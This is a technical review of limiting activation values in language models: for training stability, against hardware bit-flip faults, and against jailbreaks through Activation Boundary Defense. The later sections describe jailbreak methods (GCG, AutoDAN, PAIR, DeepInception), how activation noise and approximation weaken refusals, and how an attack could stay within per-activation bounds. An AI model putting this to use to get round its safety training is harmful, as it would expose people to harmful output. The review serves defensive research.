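Some models also limit values inside their MLP layers, which often use a function called SwiGLU. For each unit, SwiGLU calculates two numbers, a gate and a linear component. It passes the gate through a smooth curve, then multiplies the result by the linear component. If both numbers are 100, the product is about 10,000, so SwiGLU can produce very large values from moderate ones. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) mentions in a footnote that these models clamp SwiGLU but doesn't explain why.

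DeepSeek-V4's training had suffered from sudden jumps in the loss. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that clamping removed outliers and helped to stabilize training "without compromising performance". The clamp keeps the linear component between −10 and 10 and the gate at or below 10. *PowLU* (2026) presents a smooth replacement for SwiGLU that restrains the output for large inputs, also to avoid numerical instability, and reports competitive results in knowledge, reasoning and coding.

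With DeepSeek-V4's limits, each product has a magnitude of at most about 100. But the MLP layer then adds up thousands of weighted products, so its output can be far larger. In gpt-oss-20b, which also clamps SwiGLU, Chen, Tian and colleagues found activations of 43,008, and the model's highest peak was in an MLP layer's output.

Sun, Chen and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model with an extra learned key and value in each attention head, so that the head could direct spare attention there instead of to a token. This eliminated the model's massive activations. The gpt-oss models have a simpler version, a learned number that lets a head pay no attention to any token, but it did not prevent massive activations in gpt-oss-20b.

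Dynamic Tanh limits the input to each layer. As *Transformers without Normalization* (2025) describes it, the method replaces a normalization layer with

γ × tanh(αx) + β

where α, β and γ are learned. The aim was to show that transformers can train well without normalization. A successor paper, *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (2025), says that Dynamic Tanh constrains extreme values so that training converges stably, and it introduces a similar function that performs better. In the tests by Sun, Canziani and colleagues, a model with Dynamic Tanh had a peak of 153 instead of 3,818, at nearly the same perplexity.

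Limits can also make it possible to train with low-precision arithmetic, which takes less compute. *One QK Channel, Many Sources* (2026) examines training runs in which low-precision numbers caused attention to collapse. In four comparisons, limiting attention scores to a nominal 30 after problems began brought the final loss to within 0.007 of the loss in runs that normalized queries and keys throughout.

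None of these developers presents the limits as a defense against faults or attackers. Their results show that a model can learn well under a limit, but offer little evidence about whether the limit would protect the model against a flipped bit or a jailbreak.

### Clipping a finished model compared with training under a limit

Ge, Yang and Nie (2026), in *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?*, compared the two approaches. They trained small models with SwiGLU, whose gate can grow without limit, and otherwise identical models with a gate that peaks and then falls back to zero. They also suppressed large gate values in the trained SwiGLU models in three ways, without further training. The table shows how much each change added to the loss (the logarithm of perplexity).

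| Change | 9 million parameters | 30 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded gate from the start of training | −0.006 | +0.004 |
| Finished model: cap large gate values | +0.032 | +0.122 |
| Finished model: weaken them smoothly | +0.093 | +0.303 |
| Finished model: remove them | +0.403 | +0.960 |

In the larger model, capping gate values after training raised perplexity by 13%, compared with 0.4% for training with the bounded gate. Removing large gate values was again much worse than capping them.

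Ge and colleagues suggest that a model adapts during training to whatever gate it has. The models with the bounded gate still produced inputs beyond the gate's peak, but those inputs contributed much less to the result. A trained SwiGLU model has learned to use its large values and cannot adapt when a cap removes them.

These models are tiny by current standards, and the damage grew with model size, so the percentages may not hold for larger models. DeepSeek-V4 is better evidence that training under a limit works at full scale. Training an existing model further with the clamp in place might undo part of the damage, but Ge and colleagues did not test this.

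### Refusals can weaken before general quality falls

A clamp that often acts on ordinary text adds small errors throughout the model, and these may damage its safety training first. *Activation Approximations Can Incur Safety Vulnerabilities Even in Aligned LLMs* (2025) studies methods that speed up a model by calculating its activations less exactly. Zhang, Chen and colleagues applied seven of them to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then sent it 520 harmful instructions. The attack success rate was the share of instructions that produced a harmful answer, as judged by a classifier they had retrained on 120 hand-labeled examples. They measured general quality by perplexity on Wikipedia text.

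The clearest results come from TEAL, a method that sets the smallest activations to zero:

| Share of activations set to zero | Perplexity | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.05 | 0.19% |
| 10% | 8.05 | 5.00% |
| 25% | 8.09 | 28.85% |
| 50% | 8.57 | 57.12% |
| 90% | 206.47 | close to 0% |

At 25%, perplexity had barely changed, but the model complied with more than a quarter of the harmful instructions. It complied with almost none at 90%, because it could no longer write meaningful answers.

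Zhang and colleagues also added random noise to the activations of ten models and looked for the amount that weakened refusals most. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the attack success rate reached 69.23% and perplexity rose to 14.79, although they describe the effect on the model's usefulness as almost nil. Results from other models fit that description better. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the attack success rate rose from 1.34% to 56.73% and perplexity from 7.84 to 7.91. In Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the attack success rate rose from 0% to 37.48% and perplexity from 5.74 to 5.81.

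Errors in the first four to seven layers caused nearly all the damage. In those layers, harmful requests normally produce activations that resemble each other and differ from those of harmless requests. The errors scattered the activations of harmful requests until the two groups overlapped, so the later layers may no longer have detected that a request was harmful.

None of the seven methods clips large activations, and TEAL alters the small ones, which a clamp doesn't change. The study therefore doesn't establish that clipping weakens refusals. A clamp that never acts on ordinary text adds no errors, so the concern applies mainly to tight bounds, especially in early layers. Zhang and colleagues also propose adding noise to activations during safety training so that refusals survive later errors. A developer planning to use a tight clamp could similarly run safety training with the clamp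 on.

### What a capability test must include

Clipping can seriously damage a model without much change in its average perplexity on English prose, as the refusal results show. Testing for this damage properly means running the same model with and without clipping on several kinds of task, then reporting the results for each kind separately, along with how often activations were clipped.

The 5,000 texts that Chen, Tian and colleagues used are a reasonable starting point. They include 850 samples of mathematics or science, 850 of code, 400 in Chinese and 300 in less common languages, along with English web pages and reference texts. As with image networks, the bounds should come from equally varied data that is kept separate from the test texts.

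Clipping should be tested separately on long inputs because Qwen3-8B's performance on long documents collapsed when *LongAct* altered its largest query and key activations. The samples from Chen, Tian and colleagues are at most 4,096 tokens long, while the gpt-oss models accept about 131,000. The test should use inputs close to the model's maximum length and include questions about details from different parts of each input.

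Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that over 98% of the tokens in each model's vocabulary produce massive activations when they come first in a text. Most of the exceptions were rare characters from scripts with little training data. A rule that expects a massive activation at the first token could therefore make errors on texts that start with one of these characters.

Average scores can also hide a loss in one language. On a test of general knowledge in 14 languages, gpt-oss-20b answered 75.7% of questions correctly on average but only 50.1% in Yoruba. If a clamp lowered the Yoruba score by 14 points and left the others unchanged, the average would fall by one point.

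Tests on code and mathematics should have the model write complete solutions, which the tester can run or check. One wrong token can break a program. Reasoning models also write at length, and gpt-oss-20b used more than 20,000 tokens per problem on a set of competition mathematics questions. If clipping changed one token in 10,000, it would alter such a solution about twice on average, but changes this rare might not show up in a perplexity score.

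Refusals need testing with both harmful and harmless requests, since a clamp could make the model comply or refuse too often. The tester also has to read some of the answers, because automatic classifiers can misjudge them. Zhang and colleagues found that a widely used classifier marked an answer as harmful even though it explained that money laundering is illegal and suggested legal alternatives. Conversely, a model that a tight clamp has reduced to gibberish would get a nearly perfect safety score.

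## Protecting language models from hardware faults

A language model can tolerate clamping if it is applied in the right layers and doesn't alter the large activations the model normally produces. *FT2* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) presents a clamping method designed around these two conditions and tests it on seven models with over 11 million injected faults. The errors it targets can be hard to notice. In one of its examples, a model is told that Victoria has 1,548 public schools and 63,519 full-time teachers, and is asked for the number of teachers. After an injected fault, the model answers "The number is 1548."

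### Choosing which layers to clamp

Ranger clamps the outputs of activation functions, which follow most layers in an image network, but a transformer block has only one activation function, inside its MLP. Most of the block's computation happens in linear layers, which multiply their input by a weight matrix. Each attention layer contains four linear layers. The query and key layers produce the vectors used to compute attention scores, the value layer produces the information that moves between tokens, and the output layer prepares the result for the residual stream. An MLP has two linear layers in older models and three (gate, up and down) in newer ones.

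To find which linear layers matter most, Sun, Zhu and colleagues left one kind unclamped at a time and injected faults into all the linear layers. In GPT-J-6B, the rate of silent data corruption was 0.29% to 0.38% when the query, key or first MLP layer was unclamped, and 0.75% to 1.82% when the value, output or second MLP layer was.

They turned this pattern into a rule that a layer is critical if no scaling operation or activation function comes between it and the next linear layer. The query and key layers are not critical, because the model scales down the attention scores computed from their outputs. The gate layer is also not critical, because its outputs pass through the activation function. The up layer is critical, because the model only multiplies its outputs by the gate's result before passing them to the down layer. An engineer can apply the rule by reading the model's design,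 without injecting faults.

Two earlier methods for transformers protect only some of the critical layers. *Global Clipper* (2024) introduced one for object detectors. *Cross-Layer Reliability Evaluation and Efficient Hardening of Large Vision Transformers Models* introduced the other, MaxiMals, with evidence that includes more than 70 hours of exposing GPUs to a neutron beam.

| Critical layer | Global Clipper | MaxiMals | FT2 |
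|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, value | clamped | – | clamped |
| Attention, output | clamped | clamped | clamped |
| Older MLP, second layer | – | clamped | clamped |
| Newer MLP, up | – | – | clamped |
| Newer MLP, down | – | clamped | clamped |

Ranger clamps none of these layers.

### Not-a-number values and extreme values

In the 16-bit format, a flip in the top exponent bit turns most values between 1 and 2, or between −1 and −2, into "not a number" (NaN). The same flip multiplies values closer to zero by 65,536, so 0.01673 becomes 1,096.

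Any sum that includes a NaN is also NaN, so one NaN in the first MLP layer's output for a token makes the second layer's whole output for that token NaN. FT2 replaces these values with 0, so the MLP adds nothing to the residual stream for that token. The stream still contains everything that earlier layers added, which is usually enough for a correct answer.

The residual connection limits the damage when FT2 replaces a NaN with 0, but it adds an extreme value directly to the stream. Suppose a coordinate of the stream is 0.4 and the MLP should add 0.1. If FT2 has replaced a NaN with 0, the coordinate stays at 0.4 instead of rising to 0.5. If the MLP adds 1,096, the coordinate becomes 1,096.4, and the next normalization step shrinks the token's other coordinates almost to zero. FT2 can therefore correct a NaN a layer or two late, but it has to clamp an extreme value right after the layer that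 produced it.

The kind of error also depends on the layer. In OPT-6.7B, critical layers mostly produce values between −1 and 1, and flipping the top exponent bit makes these values huge. The query, key and first MLP layers produce many more values in the ranges where a bit flip results in NaN.

FT2 sets an outlier to the bound rather than to 0 because an outlier in a language model may be one of the large values the model depends on. Sun, Zhu and colleagues found a few such values in the down layer of Vicuna-7B with no fault present. Zeroing worked better for corrupted weights in image networks. In the image networks that earlier methods protected, the bounds were close to 0, so the choice made less difference.

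### Recording bounds during the first token

Ranger needs a profiling run before the network goes into use. FT2 instead sets new bounds for every prompt:

1. While the model reads the prompt and produces the first token of its answer, FT2 records the lowest and highest output of each critical layer. It replaces NaN values with 0 but does not clamp anything yet.
2. It doubles both bounds, so a recorded range of −3 to 5 becomes −6 to 10.
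3. For every later token, it clamps the outputs of the critical layers to these ranges and continues to replace NaN values.

This can work because the model processes the whole prompt to produce the first token, so the sample includes values from every prompt token. Later tokens continue the same text and produce similar values. Storing two 16-bit bounds for each of Llama2-7B's 128 critical layers takes 512 bytes.

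Without the doubling, Qwen2-7B gave more wrong answers to mathematics questions with clamps than with none, because the original bounds were too narrow and cut off normal values. As a rough estimate, if a prompt has 100 tokens and the next token's values follow the same distribution, that token has about a 1 in 101 chance of setting a new high in any one layer. With around 100 protected layers, each new token would exceed about one upper bound on average, and an answer may have hundreds of tokens.

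Widening the bounds by a quarter removed most of the damage, and every factor tested from 1.25 to 2.5 gave similar results. However, doubling the bounds makes FT2 miss errors up to twice the largest value in the prompt. That value can be in the thousands in the few layers that create massive activations, so the clamp there will probably miss many harmful errors at later tokens.

FT2 does not clamp activations while the model generates the first token. Sun, Zhu and colleagues argue that the risk is small because this stage takes less than 9% of the running time. When they injected faults into this stage in OPT-6.7B and corrected only NaN values, fewer than 0.5% of the faults led to a wrong answer. The first token of an answer is often a word such as "the", which can change without altering the answer's meaning.

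That argument fails when the first token is the answer, as in a yes-or-no question, because FT2's clamps start working only after that token. Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, injected single faults into three models on 13 tasks. A fault in the computation that directly produces the first token lowered the accuracy of Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini on yes-or-no questions from 84.00% to 79.35%. On mathematics problems with long answers, accuracy fell only from 83.03% to 82.90%.

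Huang and colleagues suggest computing the first token twice and starting again if the two results differ. This caught 82.20% of the harmful faults in the prompt and first-token stages and increased the time to the first token by 3.37%. It would work well with FT2 because it covers the stage that FT2 does not cover.

### Results on seven models

The seven models were OPT-2.7B, OPT-6.7B, GPT-J-6B, Llama2-7B, Vicuna-7B, Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2-7B. Sun, Zhu and colleagues used reading questions from SQuAD 2.0 and XTREME. They gave mathematics problems from GSM8K only to Llama2-7B and Qwen2-7B. They chose 50 questions that the models answered correctly without faults and ran 500 fault injections for each. Each run had one fault, which flipped a random bit, two bits or a bit in the exponent. A differently worded answer counted as correct if it had the same meaning.

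| Protection | Average rate of silent data corruption |
|---|---|
| Ranger | 2.83% |
| Global Clipper | 2.61% |
| MaxiMals | 0.81% |
| FT2 | 0.25% |
| FT2 with bounds from a separate profiling run | 0.204% |

On average, FT2 removed 92.92% of the wrong answers that faults caused in unprotected models. In the worst case, OPT-2.7B on XTREME with exponent faults, the rate of these wrong answers fell from 9.79% to 0.27%. MaxiMals did poorly on Llama2-7B and both Qwen2 models, whose up layers it leaves unclamped. This supports the rule for choosing layers. The comparison is imperfect because Sun, Zhu and colleagues had to rebuild MaxiMals and Global Clipper without the original code.

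FT2 increased running time by 3.42% on average and by 8.91% in the worst case. Separate profiling lowered the error rate by only about 0.05 points and was slow. Running a fifth of the training data through a model took between 4.7 and 217.5 hours on an Nvidia A100 GPU, and up to 36.7 hours on the newer H100.

### When clamping costs more than the faults

An operator without suitable profiling data might use bounds from another dataset. Sun, Zhu and colleagues tried this with OPT-6.7B on SQuAD 2.0, using bounds recorded on chatbot prompts, tweets, programming problems and translations. Without faults, the share of correct answers fell by 1.09% to 1.81%. The test used 50 questions, so one wrong answer should count for 2%. The figures must therefore involve some averaging that the paper does not explain.

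The paper compares this loss with the 0.92% to 3.03% of single-bit faults that cause a wrong answer in an unprotected model. But those percentages apply only to runs with a fault, while badly chosen bounds can cause a wrong answer in any run. Even if clamping prevented every wrong answer at the 3.03% rate, and the bounds caused only the smallest loss, faults would have to occur in more than about 36% of runs (1.09 divided by 3.03) for clamping to prevent more wrong answers than it caused.

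Real faults are far rarer. *RangeGuard* (Ko, Yeon and colleagues, 2026) cites a 54-day training run by Meta on 16,384 H100 GPUs that uncorrectable memory errors interrupted 72 times. At that rate, a single GPU would have one such error about every 34 years, or one in roughly 200 million answers if each answer takes five seconds. The hardware detected these errors, so they are only a rough guide to how often silent ones occur.

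FT2 avoids borrowed data, but its clamps could still spoil answers. The models answered every test question correctly without faults, so the 0.25% error rate includes any answers the clamps spoiled. The clamps therefore spoiled at most about one in 400 answers to these questions. If silent faults are about as rare as detected ones, even a hundredth of that rate would outweigh FT2's benefit on a healthy GPU. Justifying FT2 requires measuring its effect on many fault-free answers, including answers to difficult questions.

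Clamping makes more sense on hardware that fails often, such as a chip with a manufacturing defect. But a chip like that may produce several errors per answer, including some while FT2 is recording its bounds.

### Newer models, longer answers and repeated faults

All seven models date from 2024 or earlier and have fewer than 8 billion parameters. Answers were at most 60 tokens long for reading questions and 180 for mathematics, while current reasoning models may write tens of thousands. Bounds recorded from one prompt would have to work for all of that text. In a longer answer, each clamping error can also affect more later steps.

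Complex reasoning seems to be generally more fragile than simpler tasks. *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Models* (Sun, Coalson and colleagues, 2025) found that random bit flips harm it more, and that text quality can fall even when accuracy scores do not. In *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors*, Wen, Ma and colleagues (2026) flipped bits in the stored weights of models solving competition mathematics and programming problems. At low error rates, most of the corrupted answers were fluent but contained faulty reasoning. In programming, such answers remained the most common failure up to about one flipped bit in a billion, and above that rate every corrupted answer was a string of meaningless tokens.

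FT2's tests used standard 16-bit and 32-bit floating-point numbers but not bfloat16. Huang and colleagues found that models recovered from errors worst in bfloat16 and best with quantized integers. A clamp should limit an oversized value equally well in any format, but a larger share of random bit flips land in the exponent of a bfloat16 number because the exponent takes up more of its bits.

Assuming one fault per run may also make clamping look more effective than it is. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found in *ReaLM* that the layers they call resilient could tolerate a few large errors or many small ones, but a moderate number of medium-sized errors seriously harmed the results. Clamping turns large errors into smaller ones that may still be substantial, so on a chip with repeated faults it could produce this harmful combination.

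Injecting faults into activations also misses much of what happens inside a GPU. In *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026) flipped bits in the results of individual machine instructions. Many faults stopped the program, and over 90% of these failures came from attempts to use invalid memory addresses. Clamping cannot prevent such failures, but the operator will notice them. Of 200 silent errors Chai and colleagues examined, 178 were numerical and 22 came from reading or writing data at the wrong address. Clamping can miss address errors because they can put a number that is within range in the wrong place.

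### Faults that stay in range

A clamp also misses any flip that shrinks a value or enlarges it only slightly, but most of these errors do little damage. Ko and colleagues point out that flipping one fraction bit changes a value by at most half its size, and flipping the sign bit changes it by twice its size. In Llama-3.2-1B, flips in these bits had no significant effect until about one bit in 100,000 was wrong. Flips in the top exponent bit ruined some runs at an error rate of one in a trillion, even though most runs at that rate contained no flip.

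Small errors matter more where the model chooses between options. A mixture-of-experts model has a router that sends each token to a few of its many MLPs. Huang and colleagues found that a single error in the router can select different MLPs and severely reduce performance. A change from one ordinary score to another could be enough to cause this. Such faults are rare because the router contains less than 0.1% of the parameters. The model makes a similar choice when it selects the next token using scores from the final layer, where FT2's tests did not inject faults.

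### Correcting ranges in memory

FT2 assumes that error-correcting codes protect the GPU's memory. Ko and colleagues argue that this protection is becoming inadequate because a single defect in modern stacked memory can corrupt 32 neighboring bits. GPUs store only 16 check bits for every 256 bits of data, which is too few to restore all 32 exactly.

RangeGuard divides the possible values into ranges, gives each range a short label, and uses the same 16 check bits to protect the label of each number. When the GPU writes a block of data, RangeGuard calculates an error-correcting code from the labels and stores it with the data. When the GPU reads the block, RangeGuard recalculates the labels and uses the code to find any that have changed. It then replaces each damaged number with a typical value from its original range.

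In one version of RangeGuard, values below 2 form a single range and are repaired to 0.5, while values from 4 to 8 form another and are repaired to 4. If a fault turns 0.3 into 10³⁸, RangeGuard replaces the result with 0.5. If a fault turns 5 into 0.0001, RangeGuard replaces the result with 4, whereas a clamp would miss the error because 0.0001 is within its bounds. Both methods miss the error if 0.01 becomes 1.5. This version also replaces any damaged value above 8 with 8, which could be a poor repair for a massive activation.

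Ko and colleagues tested RangeGuard on multiple-choice science questions with realistic patterns of memory errors. Without protection, Llama-3.1-8B started to fail when about one bit in 10 billion was wrong. With RangeGuard, it stayed close to its normal accuracy up to one wrong bit in 10 million. RangeGuard slowed a simulated GPU by 0.008%.

RangeGuard requires new circuits in the memory controller, so an operator cannot add it to existing GPUs. It also does not protect against arithmetic faults, because it would calculate its labels from the wrong result. FT2 and RangeGuard therefore protect against largely different faults.

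### Checksums

A checksum can catch arithmetic errors of any size. Suppose a layer has weights 1 and 2 and processes two tokens with activations (1, 2) and (3, 4). The outputs, 5 and 11, add up to 16. Adding the activations first gives (4, 6), and multiplying by the weights gives 4 × 1 + 6 × 2, which is also 16. If a fault changes the 5 to 6, the outputs add up to 17 and the mismatch reveals the error, even though 6 is an ordinary value.

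When a checksum detects an error, the system has to repeat the calculation. A basic checksum also misses a weight that was already corrupt in memory, because both sums use the same wrong weight. With floating-point numbers, the check has to allow for rounding, so it can miss very small errors.

Repeating the calculation after every mismatch wastes computation on harmless errors. ReaLM ignores errors below a size threshold, counts the rest, and repeats the calculation only if there are too many. It is designed to save energy by running a chip at a lower voltage, which causes more arithmetic errors. For the key layer of OPT-1.3B, it reduced the rise in perplexity from 18.54 to 0.29 and used 23.11% less energy than earlier methods. The extra circuits increase area by 1.42% and power by 1.79%. These figures come from circuit designs and simulated faults.

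The energy savings were only about 3% in the attention output layer and the last MLP layer, where even a few large errors caused serious damage. Xie and colleagues explain that this happens because normalization follows these layers, so one large error distorts all the token's other values. FT2 also treats both layers as critical, and Huang and colleagues found the down layer the most vulnerable.

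FT2 classifies the value and up layers as critical, while ReaLM classifies them as resilient. The number format may explain the disagreement. ReaLM tested models that convert many results back to 8-bit integers, which caps large errors much as a clamp would, but the models in FT2 had no such cap.

Checksums can also run in software on existing GPUs. Huang and colleagues propose using them only for layers that keep the vector the same length or shorten it, such as the attention output and down layers. This prevented 80.04% to 90.31% of the accuracy loss from faults while checking only about 31% of the matrix multiplication. They estimated the overhead by counting calculations, and the delay on a real GPU could be larger because checksums also require extra memory access.

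Another option is to check each output against a limit calculated from the current input. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, an output can never exceed the length of the activation vector times the length of the weight vector. This limit needs no profiling and, apart from rounding, never rejects a correct value, but it misses errors below the limit. *Revisiting Cauchy-Schwarz Norm Bounds for SDC Detection in LLM Inference* (2026) compares this approach with checksums in bfloat16, with up to 256 bits flipped at once.

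The survey *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) describes RetryTrigger, which uses a small trained model to detect abnormal generation that may indicate a fault, then repeats the affected part. RetryTrigger prevented up to 95.33% of silent errors and increased running time by 4.12% on average. A false alarm adds some running time but, unlike an unnecessary clamp, does not put a wrong value into the calculation.

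## Limiting every activation value to resist jailbreaks

Unlike a hardware fault, a jailbreak causes no computation errors, so a clamp has no correct value to restore. *Shaping the Safety Boundaries* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2024) argues that limiting activations can still help, because jailbreaks push them out of the region in which the model recognizes harm. Its method, Activation Boundary Defense (ABD), squeezes the activations in a few layers toward a central value so that the model refuses a disguised request as it would refuse the plain one.

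### The safety boundary

Gao and colleagues ran 32,507 prompts through Vicuna-7B, a 2023 chatbot built on Meta's Llama. The prompts included 20,000 ordinary instructions, 8,556 harmful requests, and 3,951 harmful requests disguised by one of seven jailbreak methods. The team recorded the residual stream at the prompt's last token after each layer. This is a vector of 4,096 activations that the model uses to predict the first token of its answer.

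They then compressed the vectors to two dimensions, using a method that tries to preserve the distances between them. In most layers, harmful and harmless requests overlapped, and no straight line separated them. But the plain harmful requests formed a cluster, and most jailbreaks lay outside it. Gao and colleagues call the edge of this cluster the safety boundary. They argue that the model detects harm when a request's vector falls inside the boundary, and that a jailbreak works by moving the vector outside.

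*Revisiting JBShield* (2026) offers some support for this view. It describes an attack that hides the internal signal for toxic content from an earlier detector. A new detector still catches it by measuring how unusual the attack's vectors are across several layers.

### Shifting activations at random

A two-dimensional picture of 4,096 dimensions can mislead, so Gao and colleagues also tested the boundary directly. They gave the model harmful requests and shifted the vector at one layer in a random direction:

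a → a + r × u

where a is the original vector, u is a random direction of length 1, and r is the size of the shift. With no shift, the model refused more than 99% of the requests. Refusals became rarer as r grew, with a steep drop at a certain distance, between 10 and 20 in the first layer. The team uses the distance with the steepest drop as an estimate of where the boundary lies. It increased with depth, which they take to mean that the boundary is tightest in the early layers.

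The experiment probably overstates how often a shift makes the model help with harmful requests. Gao and colleagues count an answer as a refusal if it contains a phrase from a fixed list, such as "I cannot". A large shift can garble the output, and garbled text without one of these phrases counts as a jailbreak. In their example, a model asked for a hacking script seems to comply at a shift of 30 and refuses in a broken sentence at 80. At 100, it begins a slide presentation, which they count as a jailbreak.

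In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on newer models, using a judge that counted incoherent answers as safe. Random shifts raised harmful compliance from 0% to 4.6% in Llama-3.1-8B and 3.8% in Qwen2.5-7B. They chose shifts that left general knowledge largely intact, so the shifts may have been milder than the largest ones in the ABD experiment. *Probing the Safety Robustness of LLMs in Latent Space*, by Gu, Huang and colleagues, supports both results with the broader finding that minor internal disturbances can make a safety-trained model give unsafe answers. But this fragility doesn't imply that the model has a closed boundary around harmful requests.

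A simpler possible explanation for the increase with depth is that the residual stream tends to grow as each layer adds to it, so a shift of 20 is a smaller relative change in a late layer than in an early one. Korznikov and colleagues allowed for this by scaling each shift to the layer's average vector length, and still found the middle and early layers most vulnerable.

### The dispute over layers

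Earlier studies disagreed about whether jailbreaks take effect in the low, middle or deep layers, and whether the effect builds up gradually or appears abruptly. Gao and colleagues attribute the disagreement to small samples, typically about 100 prompts. When they repeated one analysis of the first layer with 100 prompts of each kind, a straight line separated harmful from harmless requests, and most jailbreaks fell on the harmless side. With 5,000 harmful and harmless requests, a straight line no longer separated the two, and about half the jailbreaks fell among the harmful requests.

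However, not all of the larger samples support the boundary theory. In layer 14, near the middle of the model, the jailbreaks fell on the harmful side in a plot of 500 prompts of each kind. According to the theory, they should have left the harmful region by that layer.

Research since then has not settled the question:

| Study | Where jailbreaks differ from other prompts |
|---|---|
| *NeuroBreak* (2025) | Little difference in early layers, a clear split in middle layers |
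| Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* | From early layers onward, in eight models |
| *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) | Mainly middle and deep layers, in models that also process images |
| *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026) | Early layers and the last few |

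Part of the disagreement may come from measuring different things. The first layers could encode the presence of role-play instructions long before later layers determine whether the model refuses. Kadali and Papalexakis caution that a layer where jailbreaks are easy to recognize does not necessarily cause them to succeed. Experiments that change activations are better evidence of cause, and the results of those by Korznikov and colleagues are broadly consistent with what Gao and colleagues report about the early and middle layers.

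Kadali and Papalexakis also report that the average length of the vectors was broadly similar for jailbreaks and harmless prompts, especially in the Llama and Mistral models. They describe the differences as "subtle, structured changes" to otherwise normal processing. This finding is less favorable to ABD, because a limit on the size of activations works best when an attack makes them unusually large, and these averages suggest that many jailbreaks do not.

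### What the rule does to each activation

ABD replaces an activation x with

x′ = α · tanh(β(x − μ)) + μ

Here μ is the center of the allowed range, α is the greatest distance from μ that the result can reach, and β controls how quickly it approaches that limit. The soft-capping in Gemma 2 is the special case where μ is 0 and β is 1/α. The table applies the rule with μ = 0 and three choices of α and β:

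| Original x | α = 1, β = 0.5 | α = 2, β = 0.5 | α = 1, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 0.96 | 1.93 | 1.00 |
| 40 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

All three choices control the outlier of 40, but they treat the ordinary value of 0.2 very differently. The slope of the rule is

αβ · [1 − tanh²(β(x − μ))]

which equals αβ at x = μ. Values near the center therefore pass through unchanged only if αβ is close to 1. If αβ is 0.5, the rule halves small deviations from μ, and if it is 2, the rule doubles them. Even when αβ is exactly 1, the change stays below 1% only for deviations up to about 0.17α.

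Gao and colleagues intend the rule to adjust outliers and leave other values alone, and they say raising β widens the range of unaffected values. This holds only until αβ reaches 1; beyond that, small deviations grow. Their search for good settings begins at α = 1 and β = 0.5, which halves ordinary deviations. If the final settings are similar, ABD trims outliers but also weakens whatever information the ordinary activations carry, harmful or not.

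The team calculates the center, μ, from 400 harmful requests in AdvBench, a standard collection, and finds α by trial. Unlike Ranger's bounds, ABD's range is not based on how a network behaves on normal inputs. The formula also does not test for harmful content, so it acts on harmless requests too.

ABD uses the same μ for all the activations in a layer. Gao and colleagues justify this by showing that a layer's activations roughly follow a bell curve, but their measure of fit would hardly change if one activation in a thousand were enormous. A limit of α = 1 would destroy the massive activations that many language models need. ABD may avoid this problem because the paper defines activations as those at the prompt's last token, and massive activations occur mostly at the first token.

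Limiting each activation also does not keep the whole vector close to the center. With α = 1, each of the 4,096 activations can be up to 1 away from μ, so the vector can be up to √4096, or 64, from the center. In the first layer, random shifts of only 10 to 20 sharply reduced refusals. An attack could therefore move the vector a long way while keeping every activation in range, much as small changes to many activations can fool an image classifier.

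As evidence that ABD works as intended, Gao and colleagues drew a ball around 80% of the harmful vectors and found that ABD raised the share of jailbreak vectors inside it from under 40% to 100%. But because ABD squeezes all vectors into a smaller space, it might also bring harmless prompts into the ball, and the team reports this measurement only for jailbreaks.

### Searching for layers and settings

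ABD needs four settings for each layer: whether to act there at all, α, β, and the share of activations to change. Trying every combination would take far too long, so Gao and colleagues use Bayesian optimization, which uses the results of past trials to choose the next one. Each trial receives the score

0.8 × (share of attacks blocked) + 0.2 × (share of layers left alone)

The search works like this:

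1. Start with ABD in layers 2 and 12 only, with α = 1, β = 0.5 and half of the activations affected.
2. Test the model on 15 of the 400 harmful requests, each with a jailbreak added. If it blocks at least 90%, test again with ten more, up to a total of 50, to make sure the result was not luck.
3. Divide the past trials into better and worse ones, and estimate how common each setting is in the two groups.
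4. Next, try settings that are much more common among the better trials, and repeat.

In a model with 32 layers, leaving one more layer unmodified adds about 0.006 to the score. Blocking one more prompt out of 15 adds about 0.053, which outweighs the loss from modifying eight more layers. The score does not measure the quality of ordinary answers, so it protects that quality only indirectly, by rewarding changes to fewer layers.

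The search mostly chose low and middle layers, including layers 5 and 12 in Vicuna-7B. Gao and colleagues take this as confirmation that these layers matter most. But the search began with layers 2 and 12, the same two layers they name for Llama-2, so the choice is only weak evidence. In Vicuna-13B, which has 40 layers, the search chose nine, including layers 26 and 29.

### How many jailbreaks it blocks

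The main test used 50 harmful requests from AdvBench that were not among the 400 used for tuning. Gao and colleagues disguised them in four ways. GCG adds a string of tokens, often meaningless to a person, which it finds by following the model's gradients. AutoDAN evolves readable prompts by combining and altering earlier ones. PAIR has another language model rewrite the request repeatedly, and DeepInception hides it in a story within a story. The table shows the share of requests blocked without ABD and with it:

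| Attack | Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| GCG | 4% → 100% | 50% → 100% |
| AutoDAN | 6% → 44% | 98% → 100% |
| PAIR | 30% → 76% | 72% → 92% |
| DeepInception | 10% → 58% | 74% → 100% |

The abstract gives an average block rate of over 98% against various attacks. This fits the results for Llama-2, which blocked an average of 98% across the four attacks with ABD, up from 73.5% without it. For Vicuna-7B, ABD raised the average from 12.5% to 69.5%, a much larger improvement, but almost a third of the attacks still got through. Gao and colleagues kept the same main results and claim in the version they published in 2025.

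A larger test on Vicuna-7B used all 520 AdvBench requests and six attacks. ABD blocked between 91.51% and 99.68% of the prompts from each of five attacks, but only 20.77% of AutoDAN's, compared with 2.50% without ABD. The reported average of 86.52% includes requests with no jailbreak, and without those it is 84.3%. The test is not independent, because 400 of the requests had also been used for tuning. Even so, ABD's success rate against AutoDAN was less than half that in the smaller test, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

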